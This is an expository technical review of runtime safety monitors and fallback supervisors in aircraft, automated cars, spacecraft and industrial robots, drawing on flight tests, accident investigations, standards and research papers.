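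In more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, the system prevented 98.45% of collisions. Many of the failures happened close to the speed at which the wings stop producing enough lift, or over very mountainous terrain. The system could climb straight ahead or while turning. Left turns were the least successful, at 96.61%, compared with 98.78% for right turns. The system also predicted the aircraft's path less accurately in left turns, and a wrong prediction means it checks the wrong piece of ground.

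False alarms were a much bigger problem. Hook and colleagues replayed more than 8,000 real flights near Los Angeles, over 3,000 hours in total, and found that the system would have intervened unnecessarily in 34.05% of the flights. That is at least roughly one unnecessary intervention per flying hour. Nearly all happened near airports, many of them during landing practice. The system suppresses its interventions in zones around runways, but these zones did not cover every case, including one in which a pilot was practising an emergency landing away from a runway.

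The replay may have exaggerated the problem somewhat, because the flight records contained position, altitude and speed but not the angle of the wings or nose, which the researchers had to reconstruct. At least one false alarm came from an error in the recorded altitude. The main difficulty is real, though, because a student practising a forced landing descends towards the ground just as a pilot in trouble does, and the monitor cannot measure what the pilot intends. The F-16 system can wait until only a violent manoeuvre will prevent a crash, and a pilot in control would rarely let the flight reach that point. A light aircraft can't pull 5 *g*, so its supervisor has to act while the flight still looks ordinary.

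### A pilot who tried to break the limits

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their safety filter, described earlier, which blends the pilot's commands with those of a fallback controller. Pilots tried to defeat the filter while flying the X-62, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and carry experimental controllers.

The team completed 14 test points at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September. In one, the filter had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly above and then below that range. In another, the jet turned to fly alongside a forbidden area, and the pilot commanded hard rolls towards it for about 25 seconds. The last tests combined limits on position, altitude and *g*, and in one the pilot repeatedly tried to break them for ten minutes.

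The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits every time and exceeded only the *g* limit, by fractions of a *g*. The engineers had enforced that limit without any simulation, by capping the command at 4 *g* on the mistaken assumption that the aircraft would never overshoot a command. Singletary and colleagues say a safety margin or a more detailed model would fix this.

The filter had other shortcomings. It intervened fairly far above the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the jet bobbed gently up and down as control passed between the pilot and the fallback controller. The team could have stopped the bobbing by giving the fallback controller more authority, but they wanted the pilot to keep some. In some tests the jet also lost speed rapidly, which no rule covered because the filter did not control airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest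 adding limits that would help prevent this.

These flights are limited evidence about learned controllers. The proof covers any controller, but only on the simplified model of the aircraft, which leaves out wind. Where the real jet differs from that model, safety depends on whether the controller happens to give commands that expose the difference. A human pilot improvising for ten minutes is less likely to do so than a program trained against the filter millions of times. Even if we treat the 14 successes as independent trials, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%.

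### Supervising learned controllers in flight

Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA had learned controllers fly the same aircraft, the X-62, in 21 test flights, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the learned controller at any time, and DARPA reported that they never needed to do so during the dogfights. Because the ultimate supervisor was a person, the flights provide little evidence of how well a simple verified supervisor would have done.

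The first experiments in spacecraft have mostly dealt with which way a satellite points, because a pointing error is less dangerous than an error in where the satellite goes. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in orbit on a satellite about the size of a shoebox. A neural network trained by trial and error in simulation had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

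The researchers built a "watchdog", a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to estimate the chance that the network will meet both requirements. They fitted it to simulated flights and then applied it to the data from orbit. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds. At about 1,250 seconds, the sensor drifted more than 30 degrees from its target, so the watchdog would have given nearly six minutes' warning. A separate score for unfamiliar conditions stayed low throughout, which was correct, since the simulations had included similar situations.

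This result is promising, but the watchdog did not predict danger or a fault. The Sun had moved close to the target direction, so the network could not meet both requirements and turned the sensor away to protect it. A supervisor that responded to the warning by switching to a fallback controller would have interrupted a correct action. The result also comes from one episode, so it cannot show how often the watchdog would raise false alarms. The researchers' framework includes separate safety filters that enforce hard limits, but they have left those results to a later paper.

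Ordinary ground testing also found problems before launch. When the team connected the satellite's processor to a simulator, they found an error in how the software calculated pointing commands and discovered that the network issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between them.

### Monitors that discarded good information

Accident investigators have documented several cases in which a monitor or automatic protection reached the wrong conclusion. None involved a learned controller or a textbook Simplex supervisor. The cases are useful because investigators could reconstruct what information each system had and how it used that information.

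In February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when one engine lost power and a second began to falter. The plane still had fuel, but the automatic system had stopped moving it to the tanks that fed those engines. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the outputs of the computer in charge had failed, so it could neither transfer fuel nor send warnings. It stayed in charge, probably because the system rated the other computer as even less healthy.

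A separate device was also measuring the fuel and could have triggered a low-fuel warning. But the aircraft's warning computer was designed to use that device only if both fuel computers had failed, and one still seemed to be working. The monitor checked whether a fuel computer was running, but it needed to check whether fuel was reaching the engines. The crew opened valves by hand and landed safely in Amsterdam.

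The crew of American Airlines Flight 903 lost good information in a different way. In May 1997, their Airbus A300 slowed too much while levelling off near West Palm Beach, Florida. It stalled, rolled violently from side to side and fell more than 3,000 feet before they recovered. During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds.

The US National Transportation Safety Board traced this to a check on the data feeding the displays. If the measured roll rate exceeded 40 degrees per second, the software treated the data as faulty and reset the displays. An airliner almost never rolls that fast, so the check was sensible in normal flight, but this aircraft really was doing so, and the pilots lost their displays when they most needed them. In effect, the monitor treated an unusual reading as evidence of a fault. Roll rate alone could not distinguish a broken sensor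 from a real emergency, although other measurements, such as the falling airspeed, were consistent with a stall.

### Protections that acted on bad information

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing people against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

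The flight computers limit the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, because too large an angle causes a stall. Three units supplied this measurement, and one had begun to send brief, false spikes. The computers had a filter for such spikes. When a value from one of the two main units differed too much from the others, they ignored the new data and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it and responded to a stall that was not happening.

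The monitor had two good measurements but acted on the bad one. The bureau found that the filter was generally very effective, and that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. No realistic test programme would have found such a rare failure. Trying to prove that one faulty unit could never cause a dive might have revealed it, but only if somebody had included spikes with that timing among the faults considered.

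In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that the computers accepted the two frozen sensors, which agreed with each other, and rejected the third, which was working.

The frozen value did no harm at first, but the computers intervene at a smaller angle of attack as an aircraft flies faster and higher. Near 31,000 feet, the limit fell below the frozen value, and the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots had to pull back continuously to hold it level until they switched off part of the air-data system, which disabled the protection. The following month, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told crews of similar aircraft to switch off two of the three air-data units if this happened.

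The A321's computers only compared the sensors with each other at each moment. A dynamic monitor might have detected, without any extra sensor, that two of them had not moved while the aircraft's speed and attitude changed.

The Boeing 737 MAX had even less protection against a false reading. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down automatically when the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's investigators found that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, activating again five seconds after each correction by the pilots. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302,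 and 157 people died in the crash.

Comparing the two sensors would have shown that they disagreed. That would have been enough to justify disabling MCAS, because an undamaged 737 MAX in normal flight is safe without it. Boeing's redesigned version compares both sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once for each high reading, and never so strongly that the pilots can't overcome it.

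MCAS shows why "do no harm" comes first among the design rules for the F-16. A false alarm from Auto GCAS produces a few seconds of climbing, whereas one from the original MCAS could continue until the aircraft hit the ground. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and quickly counteract it, which in effect made them the fallback for a faulty protection system. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before it crashed, and the crew on that flight saved it by switching off the motor that MCAS controlled.

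### What the standard requires

In 2017, ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the first edition of F3269, its standard for runtime assurance in aircraft. The standard grew out of NASA's work on ground collision avoidance. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* reports that the FAA told NASA it had found "the golden ring for certifying autonomy".

The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), covers drones that contain a "complex function", meaning any part not developed to normal aviation standards, such as machine learning or off-the-shelf software. The standard may also apply to crewed aircraft, and it allows a human to serve as either the complex function or the fallback.

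To the usual parts of a supervisor it adds an *input manager*, which checks incoming data before the other parts use it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, who worked on the revision, explain its main demands:

- *The supervisor must be as trustworthy as the job requires.* If the complex function does a job for which regulators demand the highest level of assurance, every part of the supervisor must reach that level. The complex function itself need not.
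- *The supervisor must cover every condition in which the complex function operates.* For each one, there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid the aircraft to operate in those conditions.

The standard also counts any breach of the safety limits as a failure of the runtime assurance system, however badly the complex function behaved. The 2017 edition added that repeated takeovers on one flight may mean the complex function is not working properly.

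The input manager is the part most relevant to the accidents. Among other things, it checks whether independent measurements are consistent with each other, given how the aircraft is known to behave. Such a check could have caught the frozen sensors on the A321. But the displays on Flight 903 also had a plausibility check, and it made matters worse because its limit was wrong for an aircraft out of control. Following the standard ensures that somebody considers how to check the data, but the standard cannot specify the right limits.

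### Where regulators stand

Following F3269 is not enough to get an aircraft approved. ASTM noted in 2021 that regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions, and offered the standard to help applicants make their case.

In its 2024 roadmap on the safety of artificial intelligence, the FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and it plans to begin with applications where a failure would do less harm. The agency has continued to fund research on runtime assurance, including the tests of NASA's system for light aircraft. The March 2025 report on those tests carries a notice that it is not FAA policy, and it recommends further tuning to reduce the false alarms.

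EASA has gone further towards binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, with comments due by February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. Developers would provide evidence about the training data and the learned model itself, which a runtime monitor could supplement but not replace. Under both the FAA's roadmap and EASA's proposal, regulators would not approve a learned component solely because a verified supervisor limits what it can do.

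Europe's rules for medium-risk drone flights are more flexible. Operators assess the risk of each type of mission, and the requirements for the aircraft depend on the result. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a supervisor could reduce that risk by enforcing limits on where, how high and how fast the drone flies.

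## What has happened with runtime monitors in cars?

Millions of drivers rely on a runtime monitor whenever they press the accelerator. In older cars, a cable connected the pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air enters the engine. In newer ones, a computer reads the pedal and a motor moves the throttle, so a software fault could make the car accelerate by itself. A working group of the German car industry association developed E-Gas (short for "electronic gas pedal"), a standard design for catching such faults.

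### How a throttle monitor works

The design has three levels, which Doerr, Niemann and colleagues (2009) summarise in a patent application, *Method for Controlling a Vehicle Drive Unit*:

- *Level 1 runs the engine.* It converts the position of the pedal into a target torque, or turning force, and controls the engine to produce it.
- *Level 2 checks the torque.* It interprets the pedal and the engine speed separately and calculates the greatest torque they justify. It then works out the engine's actual torque from measurements such as air intake and ignition timing. If the actual torque is higher than the allowed torque, it limits the engine or cuts off the fuel.
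- *Level 3 checks the computer.* Level 2 is useless if the processor running it has failed. In one version, which Bauer (2003) patented for Bosch in *Method and arrangement for the mutual monitoring of control units*, one control unit sends another a question and checks the answer.

Suppose a light press on the pedal justifies 80 newton metres of torque. Level 2 intervenes if the engine produces 140, whatever the cause, but not if it produces 30, because a sluggish car is less dangerous than one that surges forward.

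This monitor is less independent of its controller than a classic Simplex supervisor. Cruise control, stability control and a cold engine can all justify extra torque, and Doerr and colleagues note that every level 1 function affecting torque needs a counterpart in level 2. The monitor therefore grows as the controller gains features. For hybrid cars, they propose adding the engine and electric motor torques and comparing only the totals, which keeps the check simple.

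E-Gas is still in use. AUTOSAR (2024), an industry partnership that standardises car software, documents how to support it, and the chip maker Texas Instruments (2023) suggests it for systems other than engines. According to *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a blog post by the engineer nvdungx, the guidelines also require the car to test its shut-off mechanisms in every driving cycle, because a monitor that detects a fault but can't cut the power gives no protection.

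### The Toyota inquiries

In the late 2000s, many American drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, asked NASA whether the electronic throttle could be responsible. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry.

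The Camry had two pedal sensors, two throttle sensors and two processors. The main processor moved the throttle, and the other could cut power to the throttle motor, after which springs returned the valve to nearly idle. The system also cut fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute if either pedal sensor indicated that the driver had released the accelerator.

NASA identified two hypothetical ways for a large, unwanted throttle opening to escape these defences without leaving a fault code:

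- *Two electrical faults could imitate a real press of the pedal.* Both would need the right resistance, in the right places and at the right times. In one owner's pedal, NASA did find a partial short circuit between the two sensor signals, caused by a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal of metal. A specific second fault could then, in theory, have caused the car to accelerate.
- *The main processor's software could open the throttle while still running the engine normally.* The monitor would also have to miss it. NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a way this could happen and did not find one.

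NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that finding no proof of such a fault did not mean one could not occur. The US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out this caveat. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes him: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

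Critics disputed the conclusion and objected to the secrecy around it. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the agencies had reached their findings. The most detailed criticism came in 2013, when the software engineers Michael Barr and Philip Koopman testified for the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal Camry crash. The jury found Toyota liable. Barr, who had studied the source code for much longer than NASA, testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop a software task that controlled the throttle and also ran several of the fail-safes, and that the system might not detect that the task had stopped. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed the memory had hardware error correction, and had not examined the monitor chip's own software.

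Barr showed that a dangerous failure was possible, but no one proved that it had caused that crash, since a failure of this kind might leave no trace. His evidence is therefore compatible with NASA's findings. Barr and NASA differ mainly in how much an unsuccessful search for faults reassures them. NASA's description also shows that the pedal signal passed through the monitor chip's converter on its way to the main processor. The two processors were therefore not fully independent, and a fault in that converter could have given both a wrong pedal reading.

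Accident data could not settle the question either. NASA estimated that unintended acceleration, across all makes, was reported about once every 1.4 billion miles. Reports rose after publicity, and some involved drivers who had pressed the wrong pedal. If a few resulted from a software fault, no one could tell from the totals.

Investigators confirmed only mechanical causes. According to the US Department of Transportation, some pedals stuck and others became trapped, typically under a floor mat. The throttle monitor checked whether the car responded correctly to the pedal. It could not have detected either problem, because the sensors correctly reported a pressed pedal and the engine responded as it should.

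The driver was then the last fallback, and the open throttle made the car harder to stop. An engine at wide throttle stops replenishing the vacuum that assists the brakes, so a driver who pumps the pedal can lose that assistance. In NHTSA's tests, drivers without it had to press the pedal with 112 pounds of force to slow the car at a quarter of *g*.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking supervises the driver. Sensors estimate the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the car is closing on it, and the system brakes if a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Unlike a Simplex supervisor, it is not guaranteed to brake early enough to stop the car in time. Designers make it wait because drivers often approach other cars quickly and brake late, and they would not tolerate a system that interrupted them each time.

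Automatic emergency braking works well. The largest American evaluation comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with the government. Its January 2025 report covered about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. It found that automatic emergency braking, combined with a collision warning, reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49%, with reductions of 46% in the oldest models and 52% in the newest.

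The researchers could not randomly assign the system to drivers and did not know exactly how far or where each car had travelled, so they compared crashes that the system should prevent with crashes that it should not affect, such as being hit from behind. If cars without the system hit another car 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. This method largely corrects for differences in mileage and traffic, but less well for differences in driving style, since careful drivers may be more likely to buy the system and less likely to run into other cars.

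The evidence for pedestrians is weaker. The same report found only 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. A 2022 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes in cars with pedestrian detection, but no difference on unlit roads in the dark. One would expect this pattern from a monitor limited by its sensors, since a camera captures little detail of a pedestrian in the dark.

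These percentages also depend on the driver. In the simulated driving study described earlier, a monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after its controller improved. A system that prevents half of human drivers' rear-end crashes may therefore prevent a much larger or smaller share when a computer is driving.

False activations are harder to measure because most never appear in police reports. NHTSA has investigated nearly three million Hondas after complaints that they braked hard with nothing in the way. Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end crash, the type the system is meant to prevent, if the driver behind can't stop in time.

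A rule NHTSA issued in April 2024 would require automatic emergency braking on almost all new US cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at test speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. An industry group challenged it in court in January 2025.

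The rule includes two tests for false activations. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. The car fails if the system brakes at more than a quarter of *g*. These are sensible tests of known problems, but passing two staged tests is weak evidence of how often a car will brake for no reason over years of ordinary driving.

### A distance rule for automated cars

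An automated car cannot leave braking until the last moment and rely on a human for everything else. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of rules from Mobileye that appeared earlier, specifies how much room such a car must keep. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest acceptable gap is the stopping distance calculated earlier, less the distance in which the front car could stop:

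*d* = *vρ* + ½*Aρ*² + (*v* + *Aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* and *w* are the speeds of the following car and the front car, *ρ* is the response time, *A* is the following car's greatest acceleration, *b* is its braking, and *B* is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the following car's response time is half a second, and *A*, *b* and *B* are 3, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be at least 42 metres. If engineers assume that the front car will never brake harder than 6, the required gap falls to 23 metres. A front car that brakes at 8 will then cause a crash, even though the following car obeyed its rule. Engineers can prove the formula, but they have to choose these numbers, and cautious choices leave gaps so large that other drivers will pull into them.

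When the gap becomes too small, the following car must start braking within its response time. Other rules deal with sideways distance, right of way and evasive manoeuvres. The rules are meant to stop the automated car from ever causing a crash, but it could still be in one.

In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020) point out that the model assumes an automated driving system that never malfunctions and perfectly detects every other road user. They also note that developers usually build the rules into the software that plans the car's path, as in Baidu's Apollo system. The rules are then part of the complex controller, and a fault in the planner or the vision system can defeat them. A separate supervisor could apply the same formula, but it would still need the positions of the other cars.

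### Making the controller supply the evidence

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that this dependence on perception rules out the ordinary design for automated cars. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, avoids false alarms and catches nearly all real hazards. They argue that a conventional monitor can't do all three, because telling a real obstacle from a flurry of snow takes complicated software. In their assessment, emergency braking misses too many hazards because it may brake too late. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can avoid false alarms and catch nearly all real hazards, but only with a vision system too complex to verify.

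Their alternative is to require the complex controller to submit a *certificate* with each action it proposes. The certificate is a package of sensor readings showing that the action is safe. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is much easier than interpreting the whole scene. This resembles the proof-carrying code described earlier, except that the evidence concerns the road at that moment.

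Their main example uses lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A distant reflection shows that nothing blocked the beam on the way. To continue driving, the controller must supply enough of these readings to cover the lane ahead. It can leave out the ones it attributes to snowflakes. The monitor then checks three things:

1. Every reading is at least a stopping distance away.
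2. The readings reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section.
3. No gap between neighbouring readings is too large.

If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out its reflections, the certificate has a gap where the branch is and fails the third check. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so even a malicious controller cannot fabricate readings that show a clear road and can only choose which genuine readings to submit. The signature would also need to cover the time of each reading, or the controller could submit old readings from before the obstacle appeared.

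Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model racing car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates despite the confetti when there were no obstacles in the road, and rejected them when the researchers made the controller ignore the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand, and used an automated solver to check that valid certificates of up to 100 readings rule out obstacles above a certain size.

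The monitor is limited by what the certificate can express. It can miss a tall but very thin object standing in an allowed gap, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The controller can also cause a needless stop if it fails to assemble a good certificate when the road is clear. A more serious problem for current designs is that the controller must provide evidence for its decisions, which a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may be unable to do.

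The demonstration also used a small car at a fixed assumed speed, and mostly concerned stationary obstacles. For moving traffic, the certificate would have to support a prediction of what other drivers will do next, and no sensor can provide a signed reading of that.

### Tempe, 2018: two brakes that did not act

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an automated test car had killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software did.

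The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because it often raised false alarms. After that second, the software calculated that even its hardest permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. It then sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown, as it was designed to do. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

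Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of that second would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force. She might have survived that impact, or used the extra time to move out of the way.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system. Uber had disabled it during automated driving so that it and Uber's system would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

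Uber had therefore removed an independent supervisor and delayed its substitute, leaving the human operator, who was looking at her phone, as the only effective fallback. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's system switched on.

### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that caused harm

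An aircraft supervisor can often fall back on a standard climb. Stopping is a possible fallback for a car, but it may be dangerous in a traffic lane, so designers often make the car pull over first. Fu and colleagues propose several levels of fallback, from a simpler driving program with its own sensors to an emergency mode that uses no sensors and only stops the car. To choose between them, the system must identify what has gone wrong.

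On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

A report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi was supposed to move out of traffic after a side impact, but it should have stayed where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian. A side camera still had part of the woman's body in view, but the software did not track her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that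 an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over was a reasonable response to the crash that the software had inferred. If the supervisor used the same mistaken picture of the scene, no collision rule would have blocked the maneuver. A separate sensor under the car might have helped, as might a rule that the car must not move after any collision until a person has checked it, though that rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic. Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles to change how they responded to collisions.

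### Recalls and investigations since 2025

More recent cases involve both sensing problems and missing rules. In May 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after at least 16 minor collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Thin objects like these are hard for automated perception to detect, and a coarse lidar certificate could miss a chain that lies in the gaps between its measurements.

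In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. American law requires drivers to wait while a bus shows its red lights, since children may be about to cross. If the road beside the bus is empty, a car can pass while keeping a safe distance from everything its sensors detect. A collision monitor would not stop that car unless someone had programmed the school bus rule into the monitor.

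NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that their driver-assistance software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Some of the cars in these reports crashed. The supervisor here is again a human, who is supposed to watch the software constantly and correct it.

In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. NHTSA began investigating whether the car had been driving cautiously enough for a street near a school. A monitor that reacts only to visible people cannot brake until the child appears. To prevent such a crash, a monitor would have to limit the car's speed beforehand, assuming that a child might be behind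 any parked vehicle.

### Safe now, but can the car finish its trip?

A car can also obey every collision rule and still fail to reach its destination. Suppose it has enough charge for 20 kilometres, its destination is 18 kilometres away, and its planner orders a 3-kilometre detour. The detour is safe, but the car will run out of charge before it arrives. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) proposes a monitor that rejects such commands.

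The monitor simulates several steps ahead and approves a command only if the car would stay safe and could still visit its required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within the remaining fuel budget. Otherwise, a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane. Like the deadlines discussed earlier, the fuel budget turns "the car eventually arrives" into a rule that a monitor can check.

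Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a simple highway simulator, where they made the planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste its budget. They ran each method on the same 108 faulty trips.

| Method | Trips completed | Faults detected | Trips entering a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
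| Monitor checking only whether a mission rule is broken now | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Monitor looking ahead at safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The Simplex monitor could only score zero, because it had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. The monitor in the third row had the mission rules and detected many faults, but usually too late to save the trip. As with braking, the supervisor has to act while recovery is still possible. Looking one step ahead raised the success rate to 52%, and looking four steps ahead raised it to 72%, with little improvement beyond that.

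The result also held in a smaller test with a learned controller instead of the hand-written planner. In that test, 28% of trips succeeded without a monitor, 25% with a monitor for driving safety only, and 75% with the mission-level monitor.

The test still favoured the new monitor, because the researchers injected only the three types of fault it was built to check. A planner might fail in other ways, such as driving to the wrong address with enough fuel. The false alarm rates are also uncertain. On trips without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands. The rate varied with how far ahead the monitor looked, but did not steadily rise or fall. The success rates on those trips are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were very few trips.

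Better detection alone would not have prevented most of the failures. In all 30 failures with the full monitor, the fallback controller had taken over but could not save the trip. The monitor detected the fault late or not at all in only 9 of them, and dense traffic was a factor in 21. A fallback controller that slows down and stays in lane may avoid collisions, but it cannot find a new route to a missed checkpoint. One that could replan the trip would need many of the abilities of the planner it replaced, which would make it harder to verify.

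## What has happened with runtime monitors in robots and drones?

In many factories, a laser scanner monitors the floor around a robot arm. A safety controller slows the arm when somebody comes near and stops it if they come too close. Engineers call this *speed and separation monitoring*. The controller uses only distances and speeds, and its fallback is to brake. An arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it has stopped, so it is one of the easiest machines to supervise.

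*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The scanner covers a *protective field* around the arm and a wider *warning field* outside it. The arm works at full speed while both fields are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops if the person reaches the protective field.

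### How much distance the arm needs

The rule for the size of the protective field comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which published it in 2016 in a specification for robots that share space with people. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for installing industrial robots, took over most of that specification and has a mandatory annex on separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives the formula as a sum of six distances. In simplified notation it is

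*S* = *H* + *R* + *B* + *C* + *Z*₁ + *Z*₂.

- *H* is how far the person can move before the arm has stopped.
- *R* is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake.
- *B* is the arm's braking distance.
- *C* allows for how far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them.
- *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ allow for errors in the measured positions of the arm and the person.

Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second. The other values come from Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*: a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, and a margin of 0.25 metres to cover the last three terms.

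1. The arm takes 0.15 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, or 0.55 seconds in total.
2. In that time the person walks 0.88 metres.
3. The arm moves 0.15 metres before braking and 0.20 metres while braking.
4. With the margin, the required distance is 1.48 metres.

The arm has to move more slowly when the person is closer. At 1 metre it may move towards the person at up to 0.56 metres per second, and at 0.49 metres it must stand still.

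This calculation is similar to the one for the car, except that the obstacle also moves. The person's movement accounts for about 60% of the distance, and the supervisor cannot slow the person, so the result depends on an assumed approach speed. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), a standard for positioning sensors and guards, uses walking speeds and arm movements and does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone who ran at the arm at 3 metres per second from 1.48 metres away would reach it while it was still moving at about 0.4 metres per second.

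### What the safety controller does not know

The safety controller has no information about what the arm is doing or whether it is holding a sponge or a knife. ISO gives the example that a small, hot metal bolt can hurt someone, while a large box of paper tissues is harmless. The engineers who install the robot have to account for such differences beforehand in a risk assessment. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program, can qualify as safe for working alongside people.

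The robot standard does not cover hazards from loads such as molten metal or acid. The standard for positioning sensors does not cover material that a machine throws out, and a distance of 1.48 metres gives little protection from a part that flies out of the gripper.

The protection also depends on settings that an intruder on the factory's network might change. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 revision added requirements for cybersecurity and for preventing unauthorised access to networked robots.

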